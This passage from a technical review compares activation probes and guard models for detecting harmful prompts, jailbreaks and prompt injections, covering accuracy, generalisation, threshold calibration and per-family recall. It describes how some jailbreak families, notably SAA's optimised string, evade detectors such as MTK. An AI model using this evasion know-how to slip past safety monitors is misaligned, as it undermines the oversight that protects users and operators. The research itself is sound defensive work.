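A small neural network can separate them because it computes many weighted sums, passes each through a simple non-linear function, and combines the results in further sums. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) uses a six-layer network that reads the last token's activation at the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The network's reported size is 12.6 million parameters, but the listed layer sizes add up to about 13.9 million. Either figure is less than 0.2% of Llama's size.

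Oldfield and colleagues extend the linear probe with a polynomial instead:

$$s_n = w_0 + w\cdot z + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{64}\lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r}\cdot z)^k$$

The terms with $k=2$ capture how pairs of numbers in the activation interact, those with $k=3$ capture triples, and so on up to $n=5$. Each Gemma 3 27B activation has 5,376 numbers, so a separate weight for every pair would require about 29 million weights, and one for every triple about 155 billion. The probe instead projects the activation onto 64 learned directions $u_{k,r}$ for each degree $k$, raises each projection to the power $k$, and weights it by $\lambda_{k,r}$. This takes 1.38 million parameters in total. In the example with four prompts, the single direction $u = (1, 1)$ is enough, because the squared projection is 4 for both harmful prompts and 0 for both harmless ones.

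Training adds one degree at a time, starting with the linear probe. Each new degree learns to correct the earlier ones, whose weights stay fixed. The probe therefore works at any degree and can stop as soon as it is confident enough. Suppose the confidence limit is 90%. A prompt with a linear score of −3 has a harm probability of 0.05, so the probe passes it immediately. A prompt with a linear score of 0.4 has a probability of 0.60, so the probe continues to higher degrees. If the second degree raises the score to 1.5 (0.82) and the third to 2.5 (0.92), the probe stops at the third and flags the prompt.

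With suitable limits, early exit often performed about as well as the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more parameters than the linear probe. But an operator would hardly notice the saving, because the full polynomial needs only about 1.4 million multiplications per prompt, while Gemma needs about 27 billion per token.

The gain in accuracy is also modest. At the best layer for each of four models, the polynomial raised F1 by 0.04 to 1.35 percentage points over the linear probe. It helped more with some kinds of harm, adding almost 10 points of accuracy on Gemma for requests involving private information or social stereotypes.

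### What guard models learn

Developers usually make a guard model by fine-tuning a general language model to judge conversations. Llama Guard, for example, learned a list of risk categories and outputs a short verdict.

Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *WildGuard* that the open guards then available handled plain harmful requests reasonably well but were much worse at recognising jailbreaks. They trained a 7-billion-parameter guard, WildGuard, on 86,759 examples covering 13 kinds of risk. The examples include jailbreaks and harmless requests rewritten to look like jailbreaks, so that the guard can't rely on presentation alone. Adding WildGuard to a chat system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%.

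The examples are part of WildGuardMix, a dataset that many probe builders now use. Three people judged each prompt in its test set, and their agreement on harmfulness was only moderate. Some of a detector's apparent errors on that set may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful.

### Four comparisons

Khatri and colleagues report F1 scores of 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0. They used only WildJailbreak's plain requests, because they wanted to classify intent, so the 99.1% does not measure jailbreak detection. They also took the WildJailbreak training and test prompts from the same pool.

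On BeaverTails, the probe scored below WildGuard (84.4%) and BeaverDam (89.9%), a 7-billion-parameter guard, but well above Llama Guard 2 (71.8%). On AEGIS 2.0, it scored above both WildGuard (81.9%) and Llama Guard 3 (77.3%). Khatri and colleagues copied the guards' scores from earlier papers, so differences in test procedure could account for the smaller gaps.

Oldfield and colleagues trained their probes on WildGuardMix and tested them on its test set, using activations from layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B.

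| Detector | Parameters | F1 on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 5,377 | 86.9% |
| Neural-network probe | 1.38 million | 88.2% |
| Polynomial probe | 1.38 million | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | not public | 86.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, prompted | not public | 83.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 76.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 2.6 billion | 69.9% |

A probe with about 5,000 parameters beats a guard model with 8 billion by ten points. The speed comparison covered only the probes. The polynomial probe was slower than a neural network with early exit on small batches of prompts and about as fast on larger ones.

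Jiao and colleagues built SIREN, which reads all of a model's layers. It averages each layer's activations over the tokens and trains a linear probe on them, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. It keeps the activations with the largest weights, gives more importance to layers whose probes did well, and feeds the result into a small neural network. On Qwen3-4B this takes 14 million trained parameters. Combining layers raised the average score by about eight points over the best single-layer probe.

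SIREN was compared with guard models built on the same general models. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over seven datasets of harmful and harmless prompts and answers.

| Model that SIREN reads | SIREN | Guard built on that model | Guard's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6% | Qwen3Guard | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7% | Llama Guard 3 | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7% | Qwen3Guard | 83.4% |
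| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3% | Llama Guard 3 | 77.0% |

McKenzie and colleagues instead trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, in which the model's response could have serious real-world consequences. These include a worried patient's question as well as a request for help with a crime. They trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other collections, including medical notes and red-teaming prompts.

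The probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91, higher than fine-tuned models with 1 billion parameters and a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B. Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the largest prompted models (27 and 70 billion parameters) tended to do better than the probes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model detected 55%.

### Training data and policy

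The probes' largest leads in these comparisons come from tests where only the probe had trained on examples from the same dataset. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that the language models they compared had not been tuned for WildGuardMix, and their table omits WildGuard, which was trained on that data. The polynomial probe did worse outside its own training dataset. Its F1 fell to 57.7% on ToxicChat, whose labels follow a more permissive policy.

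SIREN also trained on the training portions of all seven datasets in its comparison, but both versions of Qwen3Guard beat it on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix. An experiment by Jiao and colleagues helps explain SIREN's lead elsewhere. When they trained SIREN on the activations of Llama Guard 3 8B, it scored 87.1%, compared with 77.0% for the guard itself and 86.3% for SIREN on the general model. The guard's activations evidently contained the necessary information. Its written verdicts probably scored lower largely because they didn't follow the datasets' own standard of what counts as harmful.

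That doesn't fully explain the lead, since SIREN also beat the guards on a collection of reasoning traces it hadn't trained on. But it does mean we can't tell from the seven-dataset averages how much of the lead comes from reading activations.

The comparison by McKenzie and colleagues is fairer in this respect, because they fine-tuned their language models on the same data as the probes. The probes' advantage was correspondingly smaller. When they later added a few examples from the test collections to the probes' training data, the probes overtook the best prompted model. They didn't give the fine-tuned models the same examples, so that result doesn't show which approach adapts better.

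### Matching the thresholds

An F1 score depends on a single threshold, so a guard that flags too few prompts can score badly even if it ranks them well. Oldfield and colleagues chose the best threshold for ShieldGemma but used Llama Guard's verdicts unchanged. F1 also doesn't show the false-positive rate. If half of the test inputs were harmless, the precision and recall that Khatri and colleagues report would imply false-positive rates of about 15% on BeaverTails and 13% on AEGIS 2.0, which are far too high for ordinary traffic.

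*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares detectors at the same false-alarm rate. Linear probes at the end of the instruction caught 25% to 37% of harmful prompts, depending on their training, and those at the end of the complete prompt caught 30% to 48%. Llama Guard 3 caught about 40%. The paper also uses the model's own refusals as a baseline, which is useful because a detector that catches only what the model would refuse anyway adds little protection. Llama Guard 3 caught about 7 percentage points more than the refusals did, while the probes at the end of the instruction caught between 7 points fewer and 1 point more.

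The choice of guard model matters at least as much. In tests from *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), WildGuard caught at least 97.5% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%, whichever datasets supplied the harmful and harmless prompts. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% when the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when they were alarming-sounding questions from XSTest. A probe that beats ShieldGemma or Llama Guard could still catch far fewer harmful prompts than WildGuard.

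### Counting the cost of activations

The claimed compute savings depend on whether the model would have computed the activations anyway. McKenzie and colleagues report that their probes use about a million times less compute than comparable language models, on the stated assumption that Llama-3.3-70B is already answering the user. An attention probe then adds about 16,000 operations per token, compared with 16 billion for a separate 8-billion-parameter model.

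Jiao and colleagues estimate that a guard needs about four times as much computation as SIREN, because it makes four passes to write a four-token verdict while SIREN makes only one. This leaves out most of the work, which is reading the prompt. If SIREN runs separately and is the same size as the guard, both have to process the whole prompt, and for a prompt of 128 tokens the verdict adds only about 2% to the guard's computation. If SIREN can reuse activations from the model that answers the user, its small network needs about 28 million operations, and the guard needs roughly 37,000 times as many.

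The gap in measured time is smaller. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports that guard models took 50 to 90 milliseconds per prompt on one graphics card. The paper's own probe took 26 milliseconds when it had to run a model to get activations, and 4 milliseconds when it shared a forward pass with a model already in use.

Khatri and colleagues report that their probe runs in less than 1 millisecond, while typical generation takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. They add the guard's full running time to the model's, but an operator with spare hardware could run the guard on the prompt while the model begins its answer, and hold back the text until the guard finishes. This would shorten the delay without reducing the hardware cost.

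Guards also vary in speed and size. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports that WildGuard takes more than six times as long per input as Llama Guard 4, even though WildGuard is smaller, with 7 billion parameters to Llama Guard 4's 12 billion. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard with 0.3 billion parameters that averages an F1 of 87.7% on harmful prompts, 1.7 points below the best guard in its comparison. The probe of Khatri and colleagues is more than 500 times smaller than a typical guard, but only about 24 times smaller than this 0.3-billion-parameter guard.

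An operator can also combine the two kinds of detector in a cascade, where a probe screens every conversation and a larger model checks only some of them. McKenzie and colleagues used a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to check the 40% of conversations the probe was least certain about, and averaged the two scores for those. This worked as well as running the larger model on every conversation. They picked the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, which makes sense in a test set where half the cases are high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, attacks are rare and the median prompt is clearly harmless, so an operator would need a different rule.

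### A new model needs a new probe

A probe's weights apply to the activations of one model at one layer. The probe may still work after a small update to the model, as Latent Guard did when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models whose activations it used. A new model's activations may be arranged quite differently, or their vectors may have a different length, so that the probe can't be applied at all. In either case, the operator has to run the labelled prompts through the new model, choose a layer, train a new probe and set its threshold. Khatri and colleagues tested their probe only on Llama-3.1-8B and say they haven't checked whether it transfers to other models.

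Retraining takes little compute by the standards of model development. Training SIREN for Qwen3-4B took six hours on one GPU. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes in up to two hours on one GPU, after computing the activations on two larger ones. But fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B as an external classifier also took them only about two hours, and that classifier can be used with another chat model without retraining because its input is text.

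A probe can be as flexible if it reads a small, fixed model that runs beside the chat model, because the small model needn't be replaced when the chat model changes. SIREN scored almost as well on Llama-3.2-1B as on Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that a small model is enough. Running it adds about 2 billion operations per token, since the probe no longer reuses activations computed while answering the user.

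## Do probes recognise harm or wording? Tests on unseen data

A probe can fail when the prompts change, even if the chat model stays the same. Public collections of harmful and harmless prompts also differ in ways unrelated to harm. For example, one may consist of short commands and another of office emails, and a probe can separate them by such features alone. That probe will still score well if the test prompts come from the same collections as the training prompts. Several researchers have therefore tested probes on collections they left out of training.

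### High accuracy on familiar prompts, low recall on new ones

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe read the last token's activation at the last layer and was a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between two groups. They trained each probe on at most 500 prompts from each of two collections, one harmful and one harmless. On other prompts from the same two collections, accuracy was above 98%.

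For the harder test, Wang and colleagues trained the probes on Alpaca as the harmless collection and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful one. They then tested the probes on three collections not used to train them. The table gives the range of accuracies across the seven models.

| Harmful training data | Familiar prompts | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
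|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

Wang and colleagues summarise this as a drop of 15 to 99 percentage points, which fits the harmful collections, where accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points, better than Dolly, where it fell by only 4 to 21. The probes failed mostly by classifying new harmful prompts as harmless. Using larger models didn't reliably improve accuracy.

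### What accuracy on a single class can hide

Each of the three new collections contains only harmful prompts or only harmless ones. Accuracy on HarmBench and AdvBench is therefore recall, and accuracy on Dolly is one minus the false-positive rate. All three figures depend on a threshold that the probe learned from other data. Wang and colleagues report no AUROC, so their results don't directly show how well the probes ranked the new harmful prompts above the harmless ones.

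A probe's recall can drop to zero while its ranking of prompts stays perfect. Suppose a probe flags scores above 0, harmless prompts score between −3 and −1, and three new harmful prompts score −0.8, −0.5 and −0.2. The probe misses all three, but the AUROC is 1 because each scores higher than every harmless prompt. Lowering the threshold to −0.9 would catch all three without flagging any harmless prompts.

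The published figures do limit what the AUROC could have been. If a probe has recall $t$ and false-positive rate $f$ at one threshold, then

$$t(1-f) \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - f(1-t)$$

because recall can't fall as the false-positive rate rises. With BeaverTailsEval as training data, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 41.7% of AdvBench and wrongly flagged 14.0% of Dolly. Its AUROC on these two collections could be anything from 0.36, which is worse than chance, to 0.92, which is fairly good.

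Some probes also ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones, which a badly placed threshold can't explain. In 14 of the 28 combinations of model, training data and harmful test collection, the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts than of Dolly's harmless ones. On Gemma 3 27B, for example, one probe flagged 10.2% of Dolly and nothing in HarmBench, so at least a tenth of the Dolly prompts scored above every HarmBench prompt.

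### Three control experiments

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned to recognise trigger words and typical ways of phrasing an instruction instead of harm. To test this, they first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only use how often words and short sequences of words occur in each class. Their accuracy on familiar data was 84% to 100%, and mostly above 95%, so wording alone is enough to separate these collections. High accuracy on them therefore doesn't show whether a probe relies on harm or wording, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

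In a second, more direct experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in four collections of prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three models classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned prompts from two of the collections, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Since neither version was supposed to contain anything harmful, the difference must come largely from the phrasing.

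This is good evidence that phrasing strongly influenced these probes. However, GPT-4o was also told to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, so some cleaned prompts may be odd sentences that still resemble the harmful ones. The experiment also did not test rephrased harmful prompts, which would have shown whether rephrasing makes the probes miss real harm.

To test whether probes react to trigger words, Wang and colleagues used the harmless half of XSTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a Python process. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts. But in *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026), probes with a different design and threshold flagged at most 1.2% of the same 250 prompts. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models fine-tuned to resist prompt attacks, which refused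 far more often when trigger words were inserted but not when other words were.

Reading a different layer or using another type of classifier didn't solve the problem, and Wang and colleagues infer that it is inherent in probing. Their experiments don't establish that, because they trained every probe on just one harmful and one harmless collection. Phrasing separated those two collections about as well as harm did, so a probe could learn either. Three of the models could themselves tell harmful prompts from harmless ones when Wang and colleagues asked them directly, answering correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four collections.

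### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Schwarz paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in a similar form, so that probes could not use topic as a cue. For example, a request to analyse a malicious program during an authorised investigation uses much the same vocabulary as a request to adapt it for an attack. The main test had 70 pairs. The probes were difference-in-means directions on five models, built from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts.

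On a broad test of AdvBench against XSTest, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.996. These fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs of harmful and harmless requests, though the harmful request still scored higher in 83% to 93% of the pairs. Classifiers trained on the same data but using only words or sequences of letters fell much further, from about 0.98 to between 0.535 and 0.567. The probes had learned something about harm that these classifiers had not, which counts against the strongest version of the claim by Wang and colleagues.

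The probes weren't reliable enough to make decisions with at thresholds carried over from AdvBench. They caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Logistic regression and two other classifiers trained on the same activations made the opposite error, flagging no more than 21% of the harmless requests but catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

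Training on some of the pairs and testing on the rest raised the AUROC to between 0.980 and 0.995 on the three models Schwarz tried. The activations therefore contain the distinction, even though probes trained on the broad data didn't learn it. But word-based classifiers trained the same way also reached about 0.955, so the pairs still contained telltale wording. Language models wrote the requests, and no second person independently checked Schwarz's labels.

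### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the loss on new data more systematically. Ordinary cross-validation mixes all datasets before splitting them, so the probe trains on examples from every dataset it will meet in the test. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes one dataset entirely, trains the probe on all the others, tests it on the missing one, and repeats this until every dataset has had its turn:

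$$\text{result}_i = \text{Metric}\big(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\; D_i\big)$$

where $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is the probe trained on every dataset except $D_i$.

Fomin applied this to about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary harmless text and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as an email. Logistic-regression probes on four models had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 with ordinary cross-validation. With whole datasets left out, the AUROC fell to 0.920 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.912 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.845 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.829 for Qwen3.5-2B. Fomin reports the drop as 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

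That is a serious loss, though far from the near-total failure in the earlier experiments. Some of the difference comes from using AUROC instead of accuracy, but Fomin's probes also had much higher recall. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench when that dataset was left out of training, while Wang and colleagues' two probes for the same model detected 15.2% and 41.7%. On HarmBench it detected 42.8%, compared with 7.5% and 29.0%. The most obvious explanation is that Fomin's training data was more varied.

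Thresholds were a problem here too, because the best one was 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another. Fomin's overall AUROC also combines scores from many separately trained probes, so differences in their scales could lower it even if each probe ranked its own test prompts well. An operator who must choose one threshold for all traffic faces a similar difficulty.

Eleven of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe could label a prompt correctly by recognising its source. A classifier that Fomin trained on the activations identified the right dataset for 89.1% of the prompts. Yet on five datasets that mixed both classes, a gap of 12.5 points remained.

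It's less clear that such cues cause the gap. Fomin split the activations into more interpretable features and examined the 50 that mattered most to the probe on Llama. Fourteen of them lost more than half their weight when some dataset was left out, which suggests they were shortcuts. But removing all fourteen lowered the AUROC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin doesn't claim that they explain the loss. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on new datasets by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so signs of harm and signs of the source evidently overlap. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

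Fomin also compared the probe on Llama with text-based classifiers at equal false-positive rates. At 3.0%, the probe caught 55.6% of the jailbreaks and Llama Guard 3 caught 28.9%, but on plain harmful requests Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% and the probe 63.9%. At 0.4%, Prompt Guard 2, which has only 86 million parameters, caught 48.5% of the jailbreaks and the probe 20.4%. Fomin works at Zenity, a security company that may have a commercial interest in such comparisons, although the main finding does not favour probes.

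### Asking the model to classify the prompt

In October 2026, David and Fomin, two Zenity employees, reported in *Prompted to Discriminate* a way to improve probes' results on new datasets with little extra compute. They append a short instruction to the user's message, telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the end of this instruction. The software then discards what the model computed for the added text, so the user gets the same answer as without the instruction. Processing the instruction's 29 tokens takes about 460 billion operations on an 8-billion-parameter model, which is far more than a linear probe needs but no more than a slightly longer prompt would take.

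David and Fomin tested whether probes recognise harm or wording by leaving out one dataset at a time from 13 benchmarks. Nine contain harmful prompts. The probe had to rank these against a shared pool of harmless prompts, so every AUROC covers both classes. To see which part of the instruction mattered, they also tried versions with the meaningless labels A and B, an unrelated fact, and a request to read the message carefully. The averages over the nine datasets are calculated from their results for each dataset.

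| Model | AUROC: no instruction | Labels A and B | "Malicious" and "benign" | Recall at 1% false positives: no instruction | Labels A and B | "Malicious" and "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.897 | 0.934 | 0.936 | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.917 | 0.944 | 0.949 | 18% | 35% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.942 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 30% | 34% | 35% |

The instruction with the real labels raised the AUROC in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of almost 4 points on Llama and less than 1 on Qwen. The labels A and B did about as well by AUROC. On Llama, however, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was much higher with the real labels than with A and B, which did worse than no instruction. On HarmBench, for example, A and B raised Llama's AUROC from 0.809 to 0.900 but lowered this recall from 24.2% to 4.5%.

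Every prompt receives the same instruction, so the words of the instruction can't reveal which prompts are harmful. Any improvement must come from how the model processes the prompt and the instruction together. When the labels are A and B, the instruction doesn't mention harm. David and Fomin suggest that a request to classify may make all sorts of distinctions easier to read, or that it may draw on the model's safety training in particular. They could distinguish between these explanations by using the same instruction with a probe for something unrelated to safety, such as the type of task, but they haven't yet done so.

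Neither explanation would mean that the probe recognises harm itself, and David and Fomin don't claim that it does. A signal that carries over to nine other datasets is unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset, but it could be a style that harmful prompts in most public collections share. The benchmarks consist of chat-style prompts, so the gain may not extend to long documents or conversations.

The results without the instruction help explain the low recall of Wang and colleagues' probes on HarmBench and AdvBench. On the same two collections, these more broadly trained probes had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 (HarmBench) and at least 0.98 (AdvBench), so a probe can rank new harmful prompts well. However, at a strict threshold of 1% false positives, recall on HarmBench was only 17% to 31%.

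### Broader data, look-alikes and the right token

Variety in the training data seems to matter most, although no study here varied it alone. Fomin's results suggest how much related examples help. Accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench fell from 71.1% when one at a time was left out of the training data to 44.6% when both were. Schwarz also built probes from a broader collection of about 3,000 requests in 43 categories, using methods that account for how activations vary. At thresholds set on that collection, the probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and wrongly flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On three further sets of pairs, they caught only 56% to 91% of the harmful requests. Schwarz changed the method, the prompt format and the data together, so the results can't be attributed to the data alone.

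Adding training data helps less if none of it contradicts a misleading cue. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, showed this with probes that detect prompt injections in material read by AI agents. In the usual test, a classifier that used only text lengths and the position in the conversation reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Kale and Vishwanath therefore added two kinds of harmless example to the training data: the same point in the same task without the injection, and a harmless notice in the format of an attack.

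With the same type of classifier, the median share of harmless look-alikes that the probes flagged fell from 95% to 11% across six models. The probes also caught slightly more of the attacks that had fooled the agent, 95%, up from 91%, at a threshold set on normal traffic. Each addition mainly removed the cue it was designed to remove. Adding just the examples without the injection lowered false alarms on look-alikes only from 96% to 89%, while adding just the look-alikes lowered them to 12%.

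The improvement carried over only partly to applications missing from the training data. On those applications, false alarms on look-alikes fell from 81% to 10%, but recall on attacks without special formatting fell from 89% to 58% at the default threshold.

The best token to read depends on the attack. When Fomin's probe on Llama read the final token of the complete prompt instead of the end of the user's message, recall on HarmBench rose from 43% to 65% and accuracy on WildJailbreak rose from 79% to 86%, but recall on injections hidden in emails fell from 71% to 29%. On Gemma 4, moving the reading position past the user's message by adding text after it helped even when that text didn't ask for a classification. David and Fomin computed a difference-in-means direction from all but one source of attacks and used it to rank prompts from the missing source. The AUROC was 0.74 without the added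 text and about 0.93 with it. The added text made little difference on Llama and Qwen, where the AUROC was already 0.93 and 0.96 without it.

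## Four internal detectors, twelve jailbreak families and a fixed false-alarm budget

Most papers on internal detectors choose their own jailbreaks and harmless prompts, so their results are hard to compare. Tehabsim and colleagues ran four internal detectors on the same jailbreaks and gave each the same false-alarm budget, either 5% or 1% of harmless prompts. The detectors were MTK, which checks how a prompt's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer; GradSafe, which compares gradients; HiddenDetect, which looks for signs of refusal in the activations; and a linear probe. For comparison, they added a perplexity filter that scores short stretches of text.

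They tested the detectors on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, using the twelve jailbreak families that MTK's developers released with their code. They trained the probe on MTK's 1,600 reference prompts, so both detectors used the same examples.

### Two sets of data behind each decision

A detector's decision depends on two sets of data as well as on the prompt. The reference data $R$ shape the score. They are the prompts that MTK and GradSafe compare a new prompt with, or the ones a probe trains on. The calibration data $C$ are harmless prompts that set the threshold. For a false-alarm budget $\alpha$, the threshold is

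$$\tau_\alpha(R,C) = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x;R) : x \in C\}\big)$$

where $s(x;R)$ is the score of prompt $x$ and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile, the value that only a share $\alpha$ of the calibration scores exceed. The same rule works for detectors that read text. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), for example, uses it with a budget of 1% for three classifiers that look for prompt injections.

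Suppose 20 harmless calibration prompts have the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, up to 1.00. For a budget of 5%, the threshold is 0.95, and only the prompt at 1.00 exceeds it. If real users' harmless prompts all score 0.15 higher, four in 20 exceed the threshold, and the false-positive rate is 20%. Recalibrating on the users' prompts moves the threshold to 1.10 and restores the 5% rate. But the detector now misses a jailbreak that scores 1.05, which the old threshold caught.

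### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured how many harmless ToxicChat prompts, written by real users, each detector flagged at that threshold.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
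| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On Llama 2, MTK would raise 236,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts instead of the planned 50,000. On Mistral, HiddenDetect stayed within the budget but caught only 3.7% of the jailbreaks.

Chance explains some of the excess false alarms. With 200 calibration prompts, the threshold depends on the ten or so highest scores, and an unlucky sample could push the true rate to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates in the table are higher. MTK also raised fewer false alarms when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated it on equally small samples of ToxicChat, so the kind of calibration prompt matters more than the number.

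One reason is that MTK and the probe both have Dolly prompts among their references. Other Dolly prompts closely resemble these references and get low scores, which makes the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. That can't be the only reason, because GradSafe and the perplexity filter don't use Dolly as a reference, and their false-positive rates also rose.

The results were similar on WildChat, another collection of real conversations, where 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had false-alarm rates above 5%. Removing the WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Thresholds set on one of the two real-user collections came closer to the 5% rate on the other than thresholds set on Dolly did, but still didn't match it exactly.

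Differences in length also contributed to the even larger jump in false alarms that Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues found for GradSafe in conversations. Their synthetic conversations were mostly two turns long, while they had matched the real ones to the length of the attacks. An operator's calibration data should therefore resemble real traffic in length as well as content.

### Recall by family at a 5% budget

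Tehabsim and colleagues then recalibrated the detectors on about 1,000 harmless ToxicChat prompts. On 500 others, MTK's false-positive rate was between 3.2% and 5.4%, close to the budget. The recalibration also lowered recall. On Llama 2, MTK's average recall over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, and the probe's fell from 95.4% to 70.5%.

The averages hide large differences between families. The table gives MTK's recall after recalibration, with the AUROC in brackets.

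| Jailbreak family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11.4% (0.942) | 0.2% (0.918) | 100% (0.981) | 2.6% (0.850) |
| Zulu | 3.4% (0.902) | 75.2% (0.975) | 68.8% (0.958) | 10.8% (0.866) |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% (0.969) | 95.6% (0.984) | 10.8% (0.925) | 74.4% (0.961) |
| nanoGCG | 42.9% (0.914) | 95.2% (0.991) | 87.6% (0.978) | 92.2% (0.985) |
| DrAttack | 58.4% (0.922) | 86.2% (0.960) | 12.4% (0.928) | 78.8% (0.957) |
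| IJP (collected from users) | 96.3% (0.981) | 93.8% (0.982) | 93.8% (0.985) | 72.5% (0.936) |
| JailJudge | 54.8% (0.895) | 87.6% (0.976) | 55.0% (0.918) | 51.2% (0.923) |
| PAIR | 76.8% (0.936) | 82.8% (0.956) | 90.6% (0.977) | 72.6% (0.939) |
| TAP | 80.0% (0.944) | 92.0% (0.975) | 82.0% (0.955) | 82.0% (0.946) |
| Persuasion, by GPT-3.5 | 73.7% (0.949) | 68.4% (0.953) | 36.8% (0.913) | 52.6% (0.866) |
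| Persuasion, by GPT-4 | 68.2% (0.951) | 72.7% (0.958) | 59.1% (0.940) | 47.7% (0.867) |
| Persuasion, by Llama 2 | 24.3% (0.916) | 40.5% (0.922) | 32.4% (0.860) | 27.0% (0.845) |

The three persuasion rows rest on only 19 to 44 prompts each, and nanoGCG on Llama 2 on 42. Most other families have 500.

SAA, a family that adds an optimised string to a fixed template, shows the clearest mismatch between AUROC and recall. On Llama 3, MTK ranks an SAA prompt above a harmless one 91.8% of the time, yet catches only one SAA prompt in 500. This is possible because the scores of SAA prompts lie close together. If all SAA prompts had the same score and 5.8% of harmless prompts scored higher, the AUROC would be 0.942, as on Llama 2, but recall would be zero at a false-positive rate of 5% and 100% at 6%. The real scores on Llama 2 come close to this, with recall on SAA rising from 11.4% to 100% as the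 false-positive rate goes from 5.4% to 7.6%. If both groups' scores followed normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.942 would mean a recall of about 72% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

The released SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request, which could have made them unusually uniform. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 SAA prompts with different requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% on Llama 2, 0.7% on Llama 3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. When they removed the optimised string and kept the template, MTK caught 93.5% on Llama 2 and 96.9% on Llama 3, so the string hides these prompts from MTK on those two models. On Vicuna, recall rose only to 6.7%.

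### All the detectors at 5% and 1%

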